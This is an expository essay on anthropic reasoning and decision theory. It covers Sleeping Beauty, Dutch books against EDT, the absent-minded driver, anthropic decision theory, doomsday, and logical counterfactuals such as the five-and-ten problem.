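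People have drawn opposite lessons from Briggs's result. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty, which would leave the halfer with a safe combination of credence and decision theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects marking down a credence rule because it works badly with a favoured decision theory. On this view, principles such as the self-indication assumption (SIA) have their own justifications, and what a person ought to believe should not shift to suit her decision theory. The argument over beliefs also continues without any bets. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) considers a Beauty who dreams. Her credence in heads is 1/2 while she dreams and drops below 1/2 once she learns that someone has woken her today, so Lewisian halfers contradict themselves by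 principles they accept.

### A room in one of three colours

Briggs's proof also depends on Beauty having the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015) dropped this assumption in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* and found a set of bets on which any follower of EDT is sure to lose, whether halfer or thirder.

In his version Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the earlier waking. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment Beauty can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one, she can buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the two rooms are opposite colours.

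| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet before | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is worth buying, since it pays 21 on average and costs 20. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Either it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Each case has a credence of 1/3, and halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree, because every case contains two wakings, one of them in a white room. The second coin therefore shows opposite with probability 2/3. A follower of CDT expects the new bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22 and declines to spend 24 on it. A follower of EDT reasons that the white and black rooms are in symmetrical positions, so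 if she accepts here she also accepts in the black room. Her expected gain from accepting is then 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys the bet.

Buying in both white and black rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 when judged from Sunday, so an updateless agent would decline. Conitzer traced the EDT agent's mistake to a biased sample. Having seen white, she has ruled out the case in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, which is the only case in which buying in a black room loses money. The black-room purchases she credits to herself therefore all look profitable.

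His argument needs one disputable premise, that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. An EDT agent who thought her choices in the two rooms were independent would turn the bet down. But that view is awkward to defend, since the two situations differ only in the colour of the paint.

### Eighteen green rooms or two

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, posed a puzzle with a similar structure. An experimenter tosses a coin and then makes 20 copies of a person. (Yudkowsky used a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and the consequences of this change come up later.) On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they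 all say yes, and penalises them if their answers differ. The copies care about one another equally.

On heads, a joint yes is worth 18 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 12 to the group, and on tails it is worth 2 × 1 − 18 × 3 = −52. Before the experiment, the plan of saying yes therefore has an expected value of 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −20. But a copy who wakes in a green room and treats herself as a random member of the 20 gives heads a probability of 90%. She values a yes at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.6, so she says yes, and so do all the others who see green.

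The conflict also arises when the agent does not care about its copies. In another version by Yudkowsky, the agent wants only paperclips, and a joint yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of a joint yes is −1 paperclip in advance and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in a green room. He took this to suggest that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on anthropic evidence, since its earlier self wants its later self to say no.

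One reader removed the anthropic element from Yudkowsky's problem. Twenty people meet and discuss strategy. A bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and each person draws a marble without showing it to the others. Those who draw green are then asked Yudkowsky's question, with the same payoffs. Nobody has been copied, and a person who draws green should clearly think it 90% likely that the bucket is mostly green, but the group would still lose money on average by saying yes.

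The 90% is therefore not the error, or not by itself. Suppose instead that each copy in a green room can buy a private ticket that pays her $1 on heads. Judged in advance, buying at price *x* brings the copies an expected total of 1/2 × 18(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × 2*x* = 9 − 10*x*, so the highest price worth paying is $0.90. An updateless agent who counts everyone's gains will pay up to that price, as will someone who has updated to 90%. The two cases differ in their payoffs. With private tickets, the copies make 18 bets if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and the extra bets make heads worth backing at that price. The joint question involves a single bet either way, but 18 people evaluate it on heads and only 2 on tails, so an average over those people is a poor guide to what the group gains from their answer.

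Switching to CDT does not help the updater. If she expects everyone else to say yes, her own answer decides the outcome, so she says yes too, for an expected gain of 5.6.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might count only her share of responsibility for the result. In a green room she would bear 1/18 of the responsibility on heads and 1/2 on tails. The expected value is then 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2, which has the right sign. The shares cancel the update exactly, because having more green rooms raises a copy's credence in an outcome and reduces her responsibility for it by the same factor. Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, but he was also uncomfortable with not updating. An agent that does not learn from its own existence and experiences seems unable to rule out being a Boltzmann brain, a momentary fluctuation of matter with a person's experiences. One reply was that a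 UDT agent doesn't need to rule this out, because it regards its decision as controlling everything that shares its computation. Nearly all the value it can affect lies near the versions that are not Boltzmann brains.

### The absent-minded driver

The conflict can arise without copies or experimenters. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who comes to two junctions on the way home. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

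A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who always drives on gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at any junction he meets, he reaches the second junction and turns off there with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and passes both with probability *p*². As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work, calculates, his expected payoff is

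4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and arrives at a junction. He always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second two times in three. If he divides his credence in that ratio, he gives 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Should he still continue with probability 2/3? Let him consider a new probability *q* for every junction on the road while holding his credence at 3/5. If he is at the first junction, *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*², as before. If he is at the second it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. Together,

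3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = (8 + 6*q* − 9*q*²)/5,

and the best *q* is 1/3. He has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn, since he knew he would come to a junction, and yet he now wants to turn off twice as often as he had planned. Piccione and Rubinstein described this as a paradox.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the planning stage and at the junction do differ, but that no inconsistency follows. At a junction, they argued, the driver controls only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other junction as fixed, which means continuing with probability 2/3. Continuing from the first junction is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, so choosing *q* here alone gives

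3/5 × 2*q* + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 8/5

whatever *q* is. He has no reason to depart from the plan. No other value of *p* has this property: with a plan below 2/3 he would prefer to continue for certain at the junction he is at, and with one above 2/3 he would prefer to turn off.

Both analyses fit Briggs's scheme. In the paradox, the driver weights each possible route by the number of junctions he meets on it, and also assumes that his choice holds at every junction. He therefore counts the extra junction twice, like the thirder who follows EDT. In the reply, he keeps the weighting but drops the assumption, like the thirder who follows CDT. An updateless driver gets 2/3 from the planning calculation and has no reason to recalculate on the road.

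It is still strange that the driver's probabilities change at all. When he sets out, the chance that he will turn off at the first junction is 1/3. At a junction it is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. In a companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and his colleagues accepted that with absent-mindedness, probabilities may change even when no new information arrives. Lewis objected to this feature of the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Here, though, the change does no harm as long as the driver combines it with the right rule for choosing.

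### Linking the decisions of different agents

In all these cases the decision-makers are copies of one another, the same person at different times, or people in matching positions. Identical agents can rely on making the same decision. Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to cover agents that differ too, and presented it as the anthropic version of the more general UDT.

ADT starts from the linking, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both decide the same way" or "we will decide in opposite ways". A linking is self-confirming if both agents' believing it leads them to decisions that make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If two identical players believe that they will choose alike, each compares joint cooperation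 with joint defection and cooperates, so the belief is true. If they believe that they will choose in opposite ways, each compares being the lone defector with being the lone cooperator and defects. Both defect, so the belief is false.

An ADT agent then proceeds as follows.

1. It looks for a self-confirming linking with the other agents who are in the problem.
2. It accepts that linking as a fact, with any agent that would do the same.
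3. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world.

The agent never considers which of the agents it is. Beauty's decisions are linked in that she makes the same choice at every waking, and the outsider's probability of tails is 1/2. The third step is then the calculation above, which gave a price of 2/3 or 1/2 depending on her values.

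Armstrong used a second version of the ticket sale to illustrate the extension to agents who differ. The two possible Beauties serve the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, and the ticket is worth 5 pence more to her if she does. Below a price of 2/3 both types want to buy, and above 2/3 plus 5 pence neither does, so at those prices the belief that they will act alike is self-confirming. Between those prices the belief can be self-defeating, because a Beauty who likes the colour might buy because she holds it, while one who does not like the colour would refuse.

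Armstrong argues that agents should accept linkings because a common ancestor, if they had one, would want them all to accept every linking that helps them cooperate, much as Beauty on Sunday wants to bind her later selves. A follower of CDT who is already in the situation has no such reason, because accepting a linking does not cause anyone else to accept it. But Armstrong also points out that CDT can itself be described as accepting a linking, namely that everyone will choose as though their decisions were independent. This linking also becomes true if everyone believes it, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves both players worse off.

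ADT is incomplete where several linkings would work and the agents prefer different ones. The agents must then negotiate over who gets the larger share of the gains, a problem Armstrong set aside. He therefore claimed only that agents who follow ADT can obtain certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. Unlike SIA and SSA, ADT can still give answers when there are infinitely many observers, provided the agents' utilities are bounded or they have finitely many options.

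### The presumptuous philosopher and doomsday

Armstrong applied ADT to the most common objection to SIA and the most common objection to SSA. The objection to SIA is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who follows SIA in favoring theories with more observers. Two theories of the universe are equally well supported, but one implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more probable. He keeps betting at those odds even when strong experimental evidence points the other way.

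Armstrong first noted that the conclusion depends on how many such philosophers there are. If exactly one exists in either universe, the large one has a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as many observers he could be, but he is less likely by the same factor to be the philosopher among them, so the two effects cancel. So suppose instead that there is one philosopher in the small universe and 10²⁴ in the large one.

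All the philosophers in the same position will decide alike, so their decisions are linked. Suppose each can buy, at price *x*, a ticket that pays 1 if the universe is large. A selfish philosopher values the policy of buying at 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* and pays up to 1/2, which corresponds to even odds and shows no presumption. A philosopher who wants the greatest total wellbeing values it at 1/2 × 10²⁴ × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* and will pay almost the full value of the ticket. Armstrong considered this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with a small probability and an enormous payoff. The altruist bets on the large universe because 10²⁴ people win if he is right and one person loses if he is wrong, so he does not need to think it likelier than the small one.

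The verdict on the selfish philosopher assumes one of Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness. If the philosopher cares only about his own body, the small universe matters to him only if he is its single philosopher, which has a chance of one in 10²⁴ from an outsider's standpoint. He should then bet exactly as the altruist does. Whether selfishness removes the presumption therefore depends on what he counts as himself.

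The doomsday argument is the corresponding case against SSA. Around 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the total over all time will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence makes these equally likely. If each of us is a random draw from all humans who ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1/2 in the short future and 1/2,000 in the long one. This makes the short future 1,000 times as probable as the long one. Under SIA, the greater number of observers in the long future cancels this factor, so the two futures remain equally likely.

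Since ADT concerns choices, Armstrong looked for a choice that would express a fear of doom. An event A has probability *p* and ensures humanity's survival, in which case the total population will be Ω. Without it the total will be ω, which is much smaller. An event B also has probability *p* and has nothing to do with survival. The agent may have a coupon that pays £1 if A happens, or one that pays £1 if B happens. For someone who cares about average wellbeing, a pound is worth less when more people share the average, so the two coupons are worth

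*p*/Ω for A, and *p* × [*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω] for B.

Since ω is smaller than Ω, the coupon on B is always worth more. With *p* = 1/2 and Ω a thousand times ω, it is worth about 500 times as much. The agent behaves as though humanity's survival were very unlikely, although it assigns both events the same probability *p*. An agent that cared about total wellbeing instead would value both coupons at *p*.

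Armstrong concluded that the apparent fear of doom comes from a quirk of average utilitarian preferences, and that there is no reason to think extinction more probable than ordinary evidence suggests. The calculation supports this in one sense, since the procedure takes the probability of survival, *p*, as an input and never changes it. But SSA was a proposal about what to believe on finding oneself among the first 100 billion humans, and the procedure only determines which coupon to take.

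## Are the anthropic puzzles solved, or turned into questions about values?

Dai remarked early on that UDT turns problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. In his version of the presumptuous philosopher, one of two rival theories implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and the experiment that would decide between them costs a dollar. Skipping the experiment and assuming the large universe saves the dollar, but if the universe is small, a power plant designed on the wrong theory blows up and kills someone.

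A follower of SIA skips the experiment because she is almost certain that the universe is large. A UDT agent keeps the probability of each theory at 1/2 and considers that its decision occurs a trillion times as often in the large universe. For every death that skipping causes if the universe is small, it saves a trillion dollars if the universe is large. To choose, the agent must decide whether a great many tiny savings can outweigh a death, which is an ethical question.

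The same conversion works for any bet. A follower of SIA buys and refuses the same tickets as someone who keeps the original probabilities and adds up everyone's gains, provided that neither counts the copies twice. SSA matches averaging over the reference class in the same way. So a follower of SIA can't show that large universes are likely by pointing to the bets her view recommends, because someone who cares about the total would make the same bets without believing that. She may reply that she doesn't care about the total and simply believes large universes are likelier, but no step in UDT depends on that belief.

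Dai saw three ways to respond. People with strong intuitions about belief and weak ones about ethics can adjust their values until the resulting choices look sensible. He had once argued on these grounds for valuing individuals unequally, according to a measure based on complexity. People whose intuitions about ethics are stronger can instead adjust their beliefs to fit their values. The third response is to conclude that the approach is mistaken because it ties belief and ethics together too closely. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two.

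A commenter under *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, the post in which Dai made the remark, took the third position, arguing that morality should be built on epistemology. The commenter also thought that setting dollars against deaths confused the matter, and proposed a version with only dust specks, in which everyone chooses between one speck in the eye if the universe is large and a hundred if it is small. This removes the question of how to weigh dollars against deaths, but not whether to minimize the total or the average number of specks. An agent that wants the lowest total takes the hundred, because a trillion times as many people would suffer the single speck. An agent that wants the lowest average takes the single speck. SIA recommends the first choice, while someone who gives the two theories equal credence would make the second.

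### Where would the preferences come from?

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asked where the preferences that UDT needs are supposed to come from. He suspected that the theory had sidestepped the problem.

The natural reply is that decision theory has always taken people's preferences as given. The walker with the umbrella supplied the numbers 8 and 10, and nobody thought that made the theory incomplete. The rival views are no better off. SSA needs a reference class that nobody knows how to choose, whereas a person might at least have an opinion about whose wellbeing matters to her.

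But Beauty differs from the walker. In everyday decisions the number of people usually stays the same whatever happens, so adding up their gains ranks the options the same way as averaging them. People haven't had to prefer one method to the other in ordinary life. If Beauty looks for such a preference on Sunday, she may find none, and if she makes one up for the occasion, her intuitions about the probability of heads may well guide her.

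Another possibility is that a better theory of agents would determine the answer, rather than leaving it to people's values. A commenter under Dai's list pointed to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. In the version that treats agents as part of the physical world, their behaviour in anthropic situations is well defined but, the commenter admitted, quite bizarre. Taking the theory at face value could mean accepting preferences that hardly anyone has, in which experiences worse than death do not matter and, among several copies of a person, only the best-off one does. The commenter disliked this, and thought that relaxing the principle behind it might turn anthropics back into a matter of preference. Dai replied that an approach at such an early stage was quite likely to get stuck somewhere.

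### Caring about oneself

People care more about themselves than about others, and this strong preference bears on the puzzles. It is an indexical value, a preference that refers to "me", "here" or "now". UDT's utility function cannot express it, because the function assigns numbers to complete histories. A history can specify that the copy in the left-hand room eats a cake, but not that this copy is me. Two copies with the same utility function rank every history alike, so neither can prefer that it gets the cake instead of the other.

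Indexical values also cause trouble for the agents that have them. Dai gave an example in the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*. An egoist is about to be copied, after which one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has no reason to favour either future copy, so it can treat itself as equally likely to become each. Taking the single unit is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 to it as a policy, and giving away the two units is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1. After the copying, the copy with the choice gets 1 from the first option and nothing from the second, so it keeps the single unit. The original egoist would have wanted to rewrite itself to prevent this, so it is not reflectively consistent. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, no one has to care about a branch that never happened, because both copies exist.

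Dai considered three ways to design a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising learner. In the second, its utility depends on the state of the world and includes, from the start, a detailed description of the agent it should favour. In the third, the agent begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. The first and third designs produce agents that would want to change themselves. The second is stable, but people are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

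An AI of the third kind, judging by its own standards, would freeze its current values and become an agent of the second kind. Dai thought that people might reason differently. Someone could decide that letting her values shrink with each observation had been a mistake, and return to the values she had before. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

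One commenter replied that selfishness needs no description, because a person's mind can point at whoever it belongs to, just as a stored file position refers to whatever data is at that place on the same computer. This explains how ordinary selfishness is possible, but it doesn't help with copying. The same pointer in two copies refers to two different people, and their conflict is the one in Dai's example.

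The infra-Bayesian commenter had a stronger reply, that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to care is irrational. The commenter compared this to impatience, which sets a person's present self against her later ones, and thought rational agents should be able to resolve either conflict by negotiating with themselves. This is convincing for an egoist who has not yet been copied. But a copy that already has to choose gains nothing from the bargain, since the other copy can offer it nothing in return. UDT can be used to work out what a selfish agent would want to become, but this leaves open whether an agent that never made the change is mistaken.

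### What a much-copied person would see

Some anthropic questions seem to have answers that don't depend on values, such as questions about subjective anticipation, meaning what a person should expect to experience next. Suppose someone goes through a long series of experiments that split her into several copies, and she keeps her memories throughout. She will find that she woke in one kind of room a definite fraction of the time. One participant in a discussion with Dai argued that this fraction must have a correct value, even though nobody knows what determines it. It might depend on the algorithms in the copies' brains, or even on the thickness of the silicon in the computers that run them.

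Dai answered that an outsider can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and that it is unclear what further fact an experiment could reveal. If each round splits a person into three, labelled A, B and C, there are 3ⁿ successors after *n* rounds. Most of them remember being A about a third of the time, but one remembers being A every time. The objector replied that coin tosses may also split observers, in a sense, and people who toss coins see stable frequencies. Counting the successors equally would explain this, but the objector was asking why they should count equally.

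Dai also gave a case in which remembered frequencies are a bad guide to action. In each round the three copies guess whether they are A, and then learn their labels. The experimenter makes one extra copy of each and gives the extra copy a cake if the guess was right. Only the original A survives to start the next round. The survivor therefore remembers having been A every time, yet if all three guess "not A", two extra copies get cake, and if all three guess "A", only one does. The objector called this cheating, because deleting people distorts the frequency. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and dies whenever it lands heads, the survivors remember only tails, but before each toss it still seemed right to expect heads half the time.

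*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) gives a more constructive reply. Suppose a UDT agent values its copies' welfare by averaging what SSA and SIA recommend, and plays a game repeatedly while keeping its memory. Each instance will then follow whichever of the two makes its memories more likely.

A simple game shows how this could work. Someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times and duplicates everyone in the game each time it lands tails. SIA weights histories by the number of people in them, so each remembered toss has a 2/3 probability of being tails, while under SSA the probability is 1/2. A record of 50 tails is about 360 times as probable under SSA as under SIA, and a record of 67 tails is about 360 times as probable under SIA as under SSA. An agent that began by giving the two weightings equal importance will bet almost entirely by SSA after the first record and almost entirely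 by SIA after the second.

An updateless agent can therefore respond to the frequencies it remembers. But both kinds of instance exist, and each has evidence that seems to favour its own view. The agent learned only because its designer had put both weightings into its values. Someone about to enter the game still does not know which record she should expect to have.

### The case for updating anyway

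In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni rejected the move to turn anthropic puzzles into questions about values. He defended an agent that follows EDT and also updates its beliefs by SIA, or by SSA with a wide reference class. Briggs had constructed a set of bets on which this kind of agent is certain to lose money. In DiGiovanni's view, the usual objections rest on what he called pragmatism, the idea that an updating rule is acceptable only if acting on it leads to choices that meet the standards of decision theory.

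He argued that Briggs's bets do not show a mistake, whether or not Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that taking every bet loses money, and commits to taking only Sunday's. If she cannot, she wakes up believing that tails is likely enough to make the new bet worth taking, and any loss on Sunday's bet gives her no reason to decline the new one. EDT recommends the best available act, and by then she can no longer choose between whole plans.

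Someone might hold that choices should be best as judged ex ante. DiGiovanni granted that he could not show this is wrong, but he saw no reason to decide as if he still occupied a point of view he had left, since the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. He added that anyone who already accepts the ex ante standard does not need a sure-loss argument for it. That is a fair point about Briggs's bets, but it makes this dispute the same as the one over whether to pay Omega.

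He also argued that refusing to update does not guarantee good results by the ex ante standard. Conitzer's coloured rooms already showed this for EDT, and DiGiovanni added another case. Ten people enter separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A person who sees her red jacket, keeps her probability of heads at 1/2 and counts only her own money expects to gain 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.50. Before the coin toss, her chance of winning was 1/20, so a policy of accepting was worth 1/20 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = −$0.40. A follower of SIA does better, since the jacket lowers her probability of heads to 1/11 and she declines. The case depends on her not caring about the others, or on her not expecting them to choose as she does, but real people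 often meet those conditions.

The positive part of his argument concerns belief alone. Let *n* be the number of observers in a world and *n*ₓ the number of them who observe *x*. If I exist in that world and am equally likely to be any of its observers, the probability that I observe *x* is

P(I exist in the world) × *n*ₓ/*n*.

If I was bound to exist in any world with observers, the first factor is 1 and the result is SSA with everyone in the reference class. If I was more likely to exist where there are more observers, the first factor is proportional to *n*, which cancels, and the result is SIA.

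A commenter objected that DiGiovanni assumed the crucial step, that I am equally likely to be any of the observers. DiGiovanni had acknowledged that one could instead say I was guaranteed to be the person I am, and had some sympathy with that view. The derivation therefore does not establish either rule, but it reduces the dispute to what "I" refers to and how likely I was to exist. Neither is obviously a question about values.

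The same commenter compared combining SIA with EDT to combining two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red first and one that adds it second, and so adding red twice. The red stands for Beauty's second waking. DiGiovanni replied that SIA and EDT are not recipes for the same thing, because SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do.

Dai objected that agents able to rewrite themselves would often have reason to stop updating and to give up indexical values. Agents that do not update would then make most of the decisions in the universe, and it would be strange if nearly all of them were getting it wrong. DiGiovanni answered that those agents were bound by their predecessors, whereas he was not. Dai replied that a person who resolves to follow today's prior could equally resolve to follow the one he had at fifteen, since he would have made the same resolution then if he had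 known about the idea. Dai left open whether updating is right for people with indexical values, so the question again becomes whether people should have such values.

### Errors in ordinary bets

The double counting behind Beauty's sure loss can also happen without memory erasure, to someone with a calculator. DiGiovanni discussed a case from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Suppose the universe is so large that *N* copies of her face the same choice. Suppose also that their calculators err independently and that she cares about all the copies equally. She is offered a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

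If it is true, 0.99*N* copies see the same report as she does, and if it is false, 0.01*N* do. Having updated to 99%, she values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × 1,000 = 0.88*N*

and accepts. Judged beforehand, the policy of accepting was worth 1/2 × 0.99*N* − 1/2 × 0.01*N* × 1,000, a loss of about 4.5*N*. She counts the calculator's reliability once in her probability and again in the number of copies who act with her.

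*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026) describes failures like this as avoidable accounting errors in mundane situations, not exotic puzzles in which one might blame the set-up. It also gives a case in which a $10 lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100 for charity. If the ticket wins, the buyer plans to make 1,000 copies of herself, all in the same state of mind. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing has a weight of 0.99, so she should be 91% confident that she has won. EDT therefore values the plan at $91, although in advance it raises only $1 on average.

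A defender of updating, who cited DiGiovanni, did not think the calculator bet was obviously wrong. They agreed that the lottery plan was bad but blamed EDT, which ranks acts by how good the news of doing them would be. A theory that ranks acts by their effects would not recommend making copies to become confident of having won. This defence keeps updating but gives up EDT, and DiGiovanni set out to defend both.

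### What the conversion leaves out

The conversion shows exactly which disagreements over a ticket's price are disagreements about value. An agent with a prior and a settled set of values can choose in every puzzle considered so far. But a person can also ask what to believe when there is nothing to choose. Suppose a machine is about to make one copy of her in a green room and nine in red rooms, and nobody will offer any of them a bet. If she asks which colour she should expect to see, UDT gives no answer. Treating all ten copies alike suggests 90% for red, and she may find it hard to believe that this figure merely expresses her concern for the people in red rooms. Or she may decide that once she knows how many copies will be in rooms of each colour, there is nothing further to know. She cannot settle which view is right by consulting her values.

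Even an agent that never asks about its own place in the world needs a prior to base its choices on. Finnveden, who was sympathetic to EDT, had a better sense of his current beliefs than of his prior. These beliefs were incomplete and inconsistent, and he could only turn them into a usable prior by reasoning. But acting on beliefs revised by a proof seemed to lead to the same double counting as acting on beliefs revised by observation, and he did not know how to reason his way to a prior without double counting.

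## Why does updateless choice need a theory of logical uncertainty?

Even with a settled prior and settled values, a UDT agent has to estimate what would follow from each of its possible outputs. Dai left this job to the "mathematical intuition subroutine". The estimate is hard to make because the output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact. If source code S returns "one box" on input X, then the statement "S returns 'two boxes' on X" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". An agent that compares the two options therefore has to estimate what would follow from a mathematical falsehood.

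Ordinary what-ifs do not have this problem. Someone who wonders what would have happened if she had missed her train can imagine a possible world in which she overslept, but no possible world has different arithmetic. Logic does not help either, because a contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion). If S in fact returns "one box", then "if S returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be full" and "if S returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" both follow. The agent needs a way to tell good logical counterfactuals from bad ones. A logical counterfactual says what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give.

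People seem able to reason about some counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, pointed out that anyone can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP. This reasoning would still seem valid after someone proved that P ≠ NP.

An agent might avoid the problem by not knowing what it will do until it has finished choosing, since it could then give each option a nonzero probability and condition on it. But a textbook Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so if it knows its own code, it gives its actual output probability 1 and every other output probability 0. It can't condition on those other outputs, because that would mean dividing by zero. A limited reasoner can be uncertain about its output, but it may work out the answer while it is still deliberating.

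### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. *Embedded Agency* writes this as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe, U, runs the agent, A, and returns the amount A takes. The agent works as follows.

1. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10 then U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
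2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist. Without one, the agent would reach the last step and take the $10.

This happens because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and return 5. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10 and a false condition implies anything. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's axioms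 can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Further thought will not correct the agent, because the proof is valid, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen.

Spurious proofs can also mislead a more even-handed agent than this one, which takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Suppose an agent looks for any proof about what the two options yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better option according to that proof. It would take the $10 in this case, because the facts about U are easy to prove. But if someone replaced U with a program that behaved identically and was much harder to analyse, the shortest proof would bypass the complicated code and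 be spurious again.

Adding uncertainty does not reliably help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Or suppose an agent is confident that it always takes the left path and believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it go right. It can now condition on going right without dividing by zero, but it concludes that agents who go right are broken and likely to come to harm. So it goes left, even if the right path is better.

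The agent could instead try each option at random now and then, which would give it data about the options it usually avoids. But these trials would show only what an action leads to when nobody could have predicted it. *Embedded Agency* describes such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. Stealing as a rare random act might succeed, because the interviewer might not foresee it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

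People rarely make the agent's mistake. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because the $5 is the worse option. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and nobody has explained what keeps people from ending up in the same position.

### Two attempts at a definition

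Soares and Fallenstein, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried two ways of making logical counterfactuals precise. They tested both on a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

One attempt uses graphs. In a CDT agent's graph, the two players' actions are separate nodes with no arrow between them. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. The UDT graph adds a node for the algorithm that both players run, with an arrow to each player's action. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and yields 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

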